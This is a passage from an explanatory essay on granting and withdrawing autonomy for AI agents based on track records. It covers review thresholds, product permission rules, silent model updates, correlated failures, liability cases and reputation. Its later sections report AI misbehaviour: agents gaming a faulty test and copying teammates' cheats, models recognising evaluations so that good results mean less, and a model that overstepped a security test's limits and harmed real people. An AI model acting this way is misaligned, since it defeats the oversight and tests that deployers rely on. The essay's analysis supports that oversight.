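The company promotes the agent when this figure reaches 95%. At the costs used earlier, a check saves more than it costs when the error rate is above about 1.5%, so 1.5% is a natural limit for leaving full review. The later limits are stricter because fewer people will see an error before the money goes out.

| Promotion to | Error rate must be below | Checks needed with no errors | Checks needed with one error |
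|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled review | 1.5% | 180 | 296 |
| Flagged cases | 1% | 280 | 454 |
| Audit afterwards | 0.5% | 579 | 928 |

These are running totals, and they assume that the clerk notices every error. If the clerk catches only 60%, the required totals of checks with no errors found rise to about 300, 465 and 965. At full review, the first 300 checks take less than two weeks. The next 165 take most of a month, because only the 200 random checks each month count. The last 500 take ten months at 50 a month. Evidence accumulates more slowly after each promotion, so a company in a hurry has to pay for more checks than it needs to stop errors.

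The starting belief has little effect here. A company that began with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which treats every error rate as equally likely, would need only 18 more clean checks at each step. The effect is larger for foreign-currency invoices, 20% of which the agent has been getting wrong. If the company starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 16 for those invoices, the first promotion takes about 500 clean checks instead of 180.

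The test is deliberately demanding. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% has a 70% chance of getting 180 invoices right in a row, while one with a rate of 1.25%, which is still within the limit, has only a 10% chance. An agent that passes can still make mistakes. Under the same model, the chance that the next *m* checks are all clean is *b* / (*b* + *m*) when *a* is still 1. After 180 clean checks, *b* is 199, so there is about an even chance of at least one error in the next 200.

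A more elaborate rule comes from Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*. Instead of moving between levels, the organisation blends the AI's recommendation with one from a method it has already validated:

final decision = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × validated recommendation

The weight *α* runs from 0 to 1 and changes as evidence accumulates. It depends mainly on the AI's validated results and hardly at all on its stated confidence. In simulations, Dixon's rule did better than five simpler ones when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was consistently poor, a simple rule that quickly returned to the validated method did better. The comparison favours Dixon's rule somewhat, because the score was the same measure that the rule is designed to maximise. Blending also works only for quantities, such as the size of an investment, and not for all-or-nothing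 actions, such as sending an email.

### Why demotion should be faster

Being slow to demote an agent usually costs more than being slow to promote it. If the agent's error rate is 0.5% and the company keeps checking all 1,000 invoices, it wastes about €2,500 a month at the earlier costs, ignoring false alarms. If the error rate jumps to 5% and the company doesn't check the invoices, it loses about €11,000 a month that review would have saved.

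A long record also makes a recent rise in errors hard to see. Suppose the agent has reached the top level with 579 clean checks, and then gets 5 of the next 50 invoices wrong. The updated estimate of its error rate is 6 in 649, or 0.9%, although the rate over those 50 invoices is 10%. The demotion rule should therefore use only recent results.

The company could move the agent down a level whenever the clerk finds at least two errors in the last 50 random checks. If the true error rate is 0.5%, each set of 50 has a 2.6% chance of triggering the move, or about once in three years at one set a month. At 5%, the chance is 72%, or 44% if the clerk catches only 60% of errors. A single severe error, such as a payment to a fraudster, should return the agent to full review immediately.

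After a demotion, the company should find and fix the cause before it starts counting results again, as MIL-STD-1916 requires of suppliers. Results from before the fault appeared shouldn't count towards the next promotion. An agent also shouldn't keep its level through a major update, because the updated system may be too different for the old record to apply.

### Separate records and permanent limits

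All three older systems keep separate records. The military standard applies its switching rules to each class of defect independently, the FAA approves each combination of aircraft and engine, and hospitals rate each activity. Separating the records makes each one smaller. If the company divides its work into 20 kinds of task, it needs at least 11,580 checks to bring them all to the top level. It should separate tasks only where error rates or consequences differ, and leave rare kinds under full review.

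Some actions should always require approval because no realistic track record would be long enough to justify removing it. Suppose a wrong transfer would cost the company €1 million that it can't recover, and a €4 check by a reviewer would catch 60% of such errors. The check is worth making until the chance of an error falls below 1 in 150,000, and showing that it has would take about 150,000 clean results on that kind of transfer. Few actions should require permanent approval, or the people responsible will stop reading what they approve.

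An agent can be given more autonomy when its actions are made easier to undo. The software engineer Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that risk and reversibility should determine the limit, however impressive a task sounds. An agent rewriting a payment system with strong tests and an easy way to restore the old version may deserve more autonomy than one writing documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

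### What agent products do

In automatic mode, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval if its software check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule for its coding agent, Codex, that interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within a rolling window of 50.

The two parts of each rule catch different problems. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on something it shouldn't do, while the larger limit catches an agent that mixes forbidden attempts with harmless actions. Codex's rolling window is probably better for long jobs, because an agent with 1% of its actions blocked would reach Claude Code's limit after about 2,000 actions, even if nothing had changed.

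Neither product demotes the agent after one block, which is reasonable because single blocks are common. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions over several months included at least one block. OpenAI found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received. OpenAI stops the agent after repeated denials, partly to discourage it from trying to get around the reviewer.

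These rules are much weaker than the factory's in other ways. They count only blocked attempts, so an error that the check misses doesn't count against the agent. Demotion is also brief. According to *Permission Modes* in the unofficial Claude Code Playbook, one manual approval resets the count and restores automatic mode, whereas a factory supplier has to pass five batches to leave tightened inspection.

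Manual approval may not be the stricter level, since people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the software did in Anthropic's experiment. A user who sees a request after three blocks has been warned that something is wrong and may read it more carefully, but nobody has published a test of this. Falling back to manual approval is probably more useful for getting new instructions from the user than for inspecting commands more strictly.

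The products do better at permanent limits. Anthropic designed its automatic check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user's own rules forbidding an action apply in every mode, including the one that skips prompts, and some actions never get automatic approval. However, users can turn off the prompt for dangerous file deletions in the mode that skips prompts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company lets Codex, when used internally, connect to expected internet addresses, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

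These coding agents do not gain autonomy based on their track record. The user or the vendor chooses the mode, and neither company describes a rule for giving an agent more freedom on a kind of task it has done correctly. Osmani recommends raising autonomy only as evidence accumulates and lists measures such as the share of defects that escape review, but sets no thresholds. A deployer that wants to raise autonomy in steps based on track record has to count the agent's successes and failures itself.

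### How the rules fail

People who want an agent promoted can choose a test it will pass, or repeat a test until it does. Suppose a manager sets the standard at 95% accuracy on 50 tasks. An agent that gets 10% of its tasks wrong will pass about 11% of the time. If it can try again every month, it has about an even chance of passing within six months. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore do so before seeing any results, should not benefit from the promotion, and should limit how often the agent can try. Osmani warns about "autonomy as status", where teams treat a high level of autonomy as an achievement. A team praised for its agent's level has little reason to look for errors.

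Easy tasks can also inflate the agent's record. If the company adds 4,000 identical monthly rent payments, all correct, to the 200 foreign-currency invoices, the agent's error rate drops from 20% to below 1%. This can happen without dishonesty if staff give the agent the simple cases and keep the difficult ones. Corrected work can inflate the record too. The military standard counts a batch only the first time the supplier submits it, and a company should likewise count an invoice as wrong if the agent got it right only after a clerk sent it back.

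Finally, people may not apply the demotion rule. When the paediatric study appeared in 2020, the body that accredits US residency programmes required them to report ratings of their trainees' skills but did not require them to use those ratings in deciding who advanced. Similarly, a company may have a dashboard of error rates that nobody is obliged to act on.

Demotion is also inconvenient. If each check takes five minutes, going from 50 checks a month to 1,000 raises the work from about 4 hours to 83, and the clerks who used to do it may have other jobs by then. A manager who can't find 83 hours of staff time will be tempted to call the errors a coincidence. The company should decide in advance who will do the extra checks, or hold invoices until someone can check them.

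Software can apply the demotion automatically, while promotion still needs a person's signature. Permission can also expire by default. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* includes an expiration date in its description of one activity for trainee occupational therapists. If an agent's level expired whenever the company missed a month of random checks, neglecting the record would lead to more review instead of less.

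## When a good record stops predicting

Last month's error rate is a good guide to next month's only if the system, the kind of task and the conditions stay the same, and if the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. An automated system can change overnight while its name and interface stay the same. Managers seldom worry about this with a clerk, who changes slowly and will usually mention that new work is unfamiliar.

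### The system changes

In spring 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster replies | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared after an hour's break | March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things |
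| An instruction to write more briefly | April 16 to 20 | Worse code |

Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning setting, but it couldn't have warned them about the bug, which had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use, and took more than a week to find. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that users had already spent weeks swapping anecdotes and benchmarks to work out what had changed. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty in August 2025, when infrastructure bugs were degrading Claude's answers.

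The changes affected the products built around the models but not the interface other companies use to access the models directly. A company that used Claude Code but tested the model through that interface would have found nothing wrong. In a track record, "the same system" therefore has to mean the same model, instructions, settings, memory and tools. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so tests that always started a new session would have missed it.

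Some vendors change the model itself without saying so. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes in 189 hosted models at 10 providers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a change in the model or its settings usually shifts these probabilities slightly. For more than four months, the researchers requested a single piece of text from each model every hour and looked for sudden shifts. They detected 37 likely changes, or roughly one per model every 20 months. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be stable. The method detects changes but does not show whether the answers have become worse. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the version named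 in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

### Testing again after each version

A deployer therefore has to repeat its tests on a schedule as well as after every announced update. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) recommend written rules for how the model may behave, tests grouped by kind of risk, and a checkpoint that blocks a new version until it passes. Their exploratory trials on several model versions suggest that tests of particular risks can reveal declines that don't show up in overall scores.

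In the invoice example, suppose an update halves the agent's error rate on foreign-currency invoices, from 20% to 10%, but triples the rate on domestic ones, from 1.25% to 3.75%. With 200 foreign-currency and 800 domestic invoices, the agent still makes 50 errors, or 5% overall. But the domestic error rate is now well above the 1.5% at which checking pays for itself, and the company may have stopped checking domestic invoices.

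Small declines are hard to detect. In Anthropic's later tests, the instruction to write briefly lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. If an agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, a company needs about 1,050 test tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it gives both versions the same tasks and looks only at those where the results differ, it needs fewer. About 600 are enough if the new version fails 5% of tasks that the old one got right and fixes 2% that the old one got wrong. Few companies have that many tasks with known answers. A saved test set will therefore catch large declines before release, but companies have to find small ones through random checks of real work.

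The company also has to decide how much weight to give the old record after an update. One option is to count each old check as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the agent has reached the highest level of autonomy with 579 clean checks, and the company now counts each as a quarter of a check. That leaves about 145. The agent needs 180 to leave full review, so it would need about 35 more clean checks. The fraction is a matter of judgment. It could be close to one after a minor fix and should be close to zero for a new model.

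Anthropic now plans gradual releases, longer trial periods and a broader set of tests for any change that might make the agent less capable. A deployer can also start a new version on a small share of the work.

### Weak spots between strong ones

Even if a system hasn't changed, its average error rate can be misleading, because it may do well on one task and badly on a similar one. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) represents tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answer at scattered points. Between them, it estimates the answer from the nearest of those points, and the estimate is least reliable in the middle of a gap.

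Gans compares this to a bridge. The known answers are pylons, and the planks between them sag more when the pylons are further apart. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who measures every span will report an average of 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the time on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

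0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The walker's average is the engineer's average plus the variance of the spans divided by the engineer's average, here 5 + 9/5 = 6.8 metres, so it rises as the spans become more uneven. If the pylons are placed at random, the walker's average is twice the engineer's. A person who can cross safely only if the walker's average is below 6 metres would wrongly decide to cross based on the engineer's report.

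A benchmark can mislead in the same way if it gives every area equal weight, or takes most of its questions from areas that the training data covered well. Gans suggests reporting the worst results for groups of similar tasks along with the average. However, the model assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the line. Much office work consists of common tasks, which the training data probably cover best, so a benchmark full of unusual questions could make a system look worse than it will be at work. The model is therefore a good reason not to rely on a benchmark average, but it doesn't show a deployer whether that average is too high or too low. A random sample of the deployer's own work avoids the problem because it measures how well the system does the tasks people actually give it.

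Better models don't necessarily have more even abilities. If builders double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the walker's average span falls to 3.4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. A new version of a model can therefore score much higher and still fail where its users don't expect it to.

Users who knew where a system was reliable would use it for those tasks and avoid it for others. Instead, they have to find its weak spots by experience, and each task teaches them only about similar tasks. Gans proves that learning this way is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly from one task to the next. Suppose invoices differ in five respects, such as currency and type of supplier, and each has four possible values. Seeing each of the 1,024 combinations 30 times would take more than 30,000 invoices,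 compared with 120 if invoices differed in only one respect.

Users can learn a system's weak spots faster if similar tasks have similar error rates. But the models that Kelly and colleagues tested often failed exactly one of four nearly identical questions, so even a careful user may not find them all.

### The work gets harder

A good record encourages people to give a system harder work, which the record may not cover. Suppose an insurer's agent mishandles 1% of routine claims and 20% of disputed claims. In its first six months, 95% of its claims are routine, and its overall error rate is 1.95%. Staff are impressed and give it more disputed claims, until these make up 40% of its work. The overall error rate rises to 8.6%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of claim.

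Longer tasks have a similar effect. If the earlier agent, which got one step in 100 wrong, moves from 20-step to 100-step tasks, the share of tasks with at least one error rises from about 18% to about 63%.

A company can predict this rise, because it can measure the new mix of tasks before anyone has counted the new errors. Each month it should record how many tasks of each kind the agent receives, how long they are and how much money is at stake. Multiplying each kind's old error rate by its new share of the work, then adding the results, gives the expected error rate. If the insurer expects 8.6% and finds 8.6%, the new mix explains the rise. If it finds 14%, either the system has changed or the tasks within each kind have become harder.

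A change in the work is easy to miss because staff may still call the claims "routine". Software should therefore sort claims by facts it can check, such as the amount claimed or the number of documents.

### A hundred clerks and a hundred copies

A record can correctly predict the average number of errors without showing the risk of a very bad day. Suppose 100 clerks each process 100 invoices a day, and each independently has a 1% chance per day of misreading a rule and getting all 100 wrong. The company then replaces them with 100 copies of one agent, which also has a 1% chance per day of misreading a rule, but all the copies misread it together. The average is still 100 wrong invoices a day, but on about one day in 100, all 10,000 are wrong.

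| | 100 clerks | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong invoices per day | 100 | 100 |
| Days with no wrong invoices | 37% | 99% |
| Days with at least 500 wrong invoices | 0.3% | 1% |
| Days with all 10,000 invoices wrong | Practically none | 1% |

If staff can correct 500 invoices a day, they will nearly always correct the clerks' mistakes within a day. But they will need 20 working days to correct the mistakes from one bad day with the copies, and by then many of the payments may be unrecoverable.

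Real copies are rarely identical in this way, because they receive different invoices. If *n* workers each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two workers' failures, the standard deviation of the number that fail on a given day is

√[*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)]

For the independent clerks this is about 1, and for the identical copies about 10. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 3.3.

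A long clean record is also much weaker evidence that the copies are reliable. They have about an even chance of going 69 days without a bad day, which would mean 690,000 invoices processed correctly. If the company applied the rule of three to those invoices, it would conclude that the error rate is below about 0.0004%, when it is really 1%. The rule fails here because it assumes the invoices are independent, when only the days are. Applied to the 69 clean days, it shows only that the chance of a bad day is below about 4.3%.

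Checking a few invoices early each morning is a precaution that takes little effort. If every invoice is wrong, a clerk who catches 60% of errors has only a 1% chance of missing all of the first five. A daily limit on payments caps the loss if the clerk misses them. Updating a few copies of the system at a time protects against a faulty update, but not against a new tax rule that every version mishandles. The company needs people or a different system that can take over in that case.

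A fault in a widely used automated system can quickly affect far more people than a bad human adviser could. OpenAI took two days to release a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too flattering. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies can also fail together because they influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from their teammates. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agent sessions, about 80% of which used GPT-5.6 Luna.

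Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

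When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The share of these agents that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained an accepted cheat.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) cheated too. A teammate's warning worked much better if the software had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was labelled "accepted".

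The effect could also carry over to new work. When agents moved to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

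Vaid suggests that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission. Agents can also learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test that honest code can't, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too. Even among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. A sentence that most managers would consider harmless can therefore make an agent's earlier record a poor guide to what it will do.

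These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Cheating has also spread outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that found fraudulent proofs in a shared library while looking for good techniques. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* covers a separate case where the spread is less clear, because the agents that came across others' exploits had probably been looking for ways to cheat already. Nobody knows how strongly cheating spreads in everyday use.

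This kind of failure can improve the record, which is its worst feature for a deployer. Only code that cheated passed the faulty test, so a dashboard of passed tests would have shown the team improving as the cheating spread. To detect this, the deployer can hide some tests from the agents and watch for a growing gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

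A deployer should also test agents in the kind of team they will work in, and some of those tests should include a cheat planted in the shared record. The deployer should start each new task in a fresh session. Removing rejected cheats from the record also seems sensible, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

### When the system recognises a test

People often work more carefully when a manager is watching, which is one reason for unannounced checks. Some AI models can recognise even an unannounced test from its content. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that one model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Good results are weaker evidence when a model suspects a test, even though the suspicion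 won't necessarily change its behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem while investigating a July 2026 incident in which a model went beyond the limits of a security test and acted against real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported how eight models behaved in simulations of similar situations. Newer models from the same developer took far fewer forbidden actions than the model in the incident, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests more often.

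They also found that asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for observing it. When asked directly, most of the models said that a certain action would harm real people, then often took that action when they continued the task. All of these results come from cybersecurity exercises with some safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often an office agent would misbehave. But a deployer shouldn't treat a model's good answers about a rule as a record of following it.

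Tests can be much weaker evidence if the agent recognises them as tests. Suppose an agent passes 300 tests of whether it respects a limit. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on how often it breaks the limit is 1%. If it recognised 80% of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves at work, only the other 60 count, and the upper bound rises to 5%.

Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In the July incident, the model described real people as simulated parts of the exercise, often for reasons that didn't support the conclusion. A model's belief that nothing is at stake is therefore a poor excuse for bad behaviour in a test, since it may believe the same thing in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated.

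The best remedy for most deployers is to base the record on real work and check a random sample afterwards, so that nothing in the task reveals which outputs will be in the sample. Tests are still necessary for situations too dangerous or too rare to wait for. Where possible, they should copy real past cases, with the same files, tools and interruptions. If the agent breaks a rule more often in real work than in comparable tests, the deployer should stop counting the tests towards the agent's autonomy until someone finds out why.

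## Reputation, liability and legal duties

Most employers trust their staff with far more work than they can check, partly because careless work may cost the staff money later. Reputation is what others believe about a worker, firm or product based on past conduct, and the future business that depends on that belief. It gives people a reason to prevent even the errors that no reviewer would catch. An AI agent has no future income to protect, so someone else has to have that incentive.

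### How reputation disciplines people and firms

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the incentive that reputation gives employees in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982). In the model, nobody knows how able a manager is, and each year's results depend on ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the results, which they use to estimate the manager's ability and set later wages. The manager therefore works hard now to look able later. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't mislead them, but a manager who worked less than they expected would look less able than they are.

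The incentive is strongest early in a career. Suppose employers give their first impression of a manager as much weight as one year's results. The first year's results then make up half of their estimate, so improving them by €10,000 raises the estimate by €5,000. The tenth year's results make up only one eleventh of the estimate, so the same improvement raises it by about €900. A long record therefore weakens the incentive, unless ability can change and employers have to keep updating their estimate.

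Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made a similar argument about firms in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Customers who can't judge quality in advance pay a premium to firms they trust. A firm that cheats them saves money once but loses the premium for good. If the premium is worth *π* a year and the interest rate is *r*, all the future premiums together are worth *π*/*r* today. Adding a chance *d* that customers find out, honesty pays when

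*d* × *π* / *r* > *G*

where *G* is the one-off saving from cheating. Suppose an accounting firm can save €100,000 by skipping its checks, and the interest rate is 10%. If customers are certain to notice, a premium of €10,000 a year is enough to keep the firm honest. If the chance is only 10%, it takes €100,000 a year. Reputation therefore protects customers well against faults they will recognise and poorly against the plausible errors that even reviewers miss.

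### What seller ratings achieve

Online ratings make reputation measurable. In an experiment that Paul Resnick and colleagues published in 2006, an experienced eBay seller offered matched batches of old postcards under an established name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found in 2010 that eBay sellers' sales grew by about 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week after it. Michael Luca estimated that an extra star on the review site Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect was limited to independent restaurants, probably because diners already knew what to expect from chains.

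Ratings also have well-known faults. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that the average eBay seller had 99.3% positive feedback and the median seller 100%, which makes it hard to tell good sellers from mediocre ones. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden attribute the steady rise in ratings on a freelance marketplace to clients' reluctance to harm the people they rate. People can also sometimes escape bad ratings by starting again under a new name. Eric Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that if anyone can do this, everyone has reason to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones.

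Conversely, a vendor can replace the model in an automated system but keep the product's name, so the new version inherits a reputation based on the old version's performance.

### Who has something to lose

When an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, the error can harm the agent's developer, its deployer or the person who signed off on the payment. The developer sells to many customers, so a fault that many of them notice does it serious harm, while one that affects only one company's foreign-currency invoices may do it none. The deployer can lose its own customers, but only over errors they trace back to it. The person who signed off is the easiest to identify and often has the most to lose, since a fine or a lost licence can end a career.

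Economists have also asked whether a market could discipline the agents themselves. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a software evaluation without solving the problem. Its objective gives weight both to the firm's profit and to a score from the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. An agent that diverts some capacity will settle at the point where

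share of profit the firm expects to keep × extra profit from one more unit of useful work = extra score from one more unit of diversion

If all agents divert more, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which encourages the agents to do more of it. But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output without affecting the agents' scores. As disaster becomes more likely, useful work becomes less rewarding compared with the score, and the agents divert still more.

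With one set of illustrative numbers, the two forces could lead agents in the same economy to settle at diverting either about 3% of capacity or about 87%. The formula for the chance of disaster gives about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. If every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off.

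Discipline in the model works through wages and prices. No agent loses customers or reputation, so the model doesn't show that markets punish unreliable agents. The discipline also works only on agents whose objective includes the firm's profit. To find plausible values, Pinter used estimates from leading language models, and the central estimates implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is very weak evidence, because nobody has measured these quantities and the estimates were guesses about systems like the language models themselves.

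### Who has had to answer for machine errors

Courts have so far readily found a responsible party. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 it rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a passenger should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

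The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. The ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot fits that principle, because the airline could have tested the chatbot once for everybody, while each passenger would have had to check every answer.

The lawyer who signs a brief is the person who can most easily keep invented citations out of it. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes a more recent one. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer couldn't explain them and denied using generative AI to write that section. The court struck out the citations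 and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It did not have to decide where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify the authorities they cite whether or not they use AI.

A firm's policies don't necessarily protect the individual. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and cited real cases with made-up quotations. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The firm had adopted rules on AI and trained over 200 staff. It received no penalty, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself. Buying a specialist tool doesn't remove the duty to check its output either. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which legal research systems that look up real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

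It is hard to tell whether the penalties work. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 2,334 by late November 2026. But the quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no licence or professional reputation to lose.

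Part of the fall may also disappear as more cases from the most recent quarters are added. The quarterly figures imply 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 712 in late December 2025, so many cases seem to enter it late.

Consultants sell their reputation even more directly than lawyers do. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 after an academic found invented references in a report it had written for the Australian government. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. The chance of discovery was probably low, since itrested on an outsider with the right expertise happening to read the footnotes. The prospect of a refund gives a firm little reason to check for errors that nobody outside it can recognise.

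### Putting names on the work

An institution that can't review everything it receives can make authors risk more on each submission. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 edition. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or many more without new rules.

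STOC's previous edition required authors to hide their names from reviewers, according to its *General Information*. Now authors must give their names, and the organisers post every submission publicly. An author who submits a careless paper therefore risks embarrassment in front of colleagues, even if reviewers never read it closely. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, so a weak paper also uses a place that a better one could have had. STOC allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but authors must be human, take responsibility for the paper and disclose any substantial use of AI.

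Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Reviewers can thus sort papers with little effort before an expert studies the proofs, since someone who doesn't understand a result will find it harder to explain on camera. Judging talks will also count against some good researchers who are poor speakers.

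The public list showed 1,665 papers, slightly above the expected range. The rules did not keep submissions at their usual level, though there might have been more without them. Nobody yet knows whether the papers are better.

Showing reviewers the names on a paper can also bias them. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran an experiment at a computer science conference in 2017 in which only some reviewers could see who had written each paper. Their odds of recommending a paper by a famous author were about 1.6 times those of reviewers who saw no names. A reputation system gives established people the benefit of the doubt, and STOC's may make it harder for an unknown student to get a fair reading. It also does little to deter someone outside the field who has no reputation there to lose.

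Other conferences also rely on authors taking responsibility, but don't go as far. FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and remain fully responsible for the work, as Jacobs, Gama and colleagues explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (2026).

### When institutions presume the machine is right

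An institution can also wrongly punish people for a machine's errors if it treats the machine's record as proof against them. Britain's Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Faults in the system sometimes made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up the money, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence.

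In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, said at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

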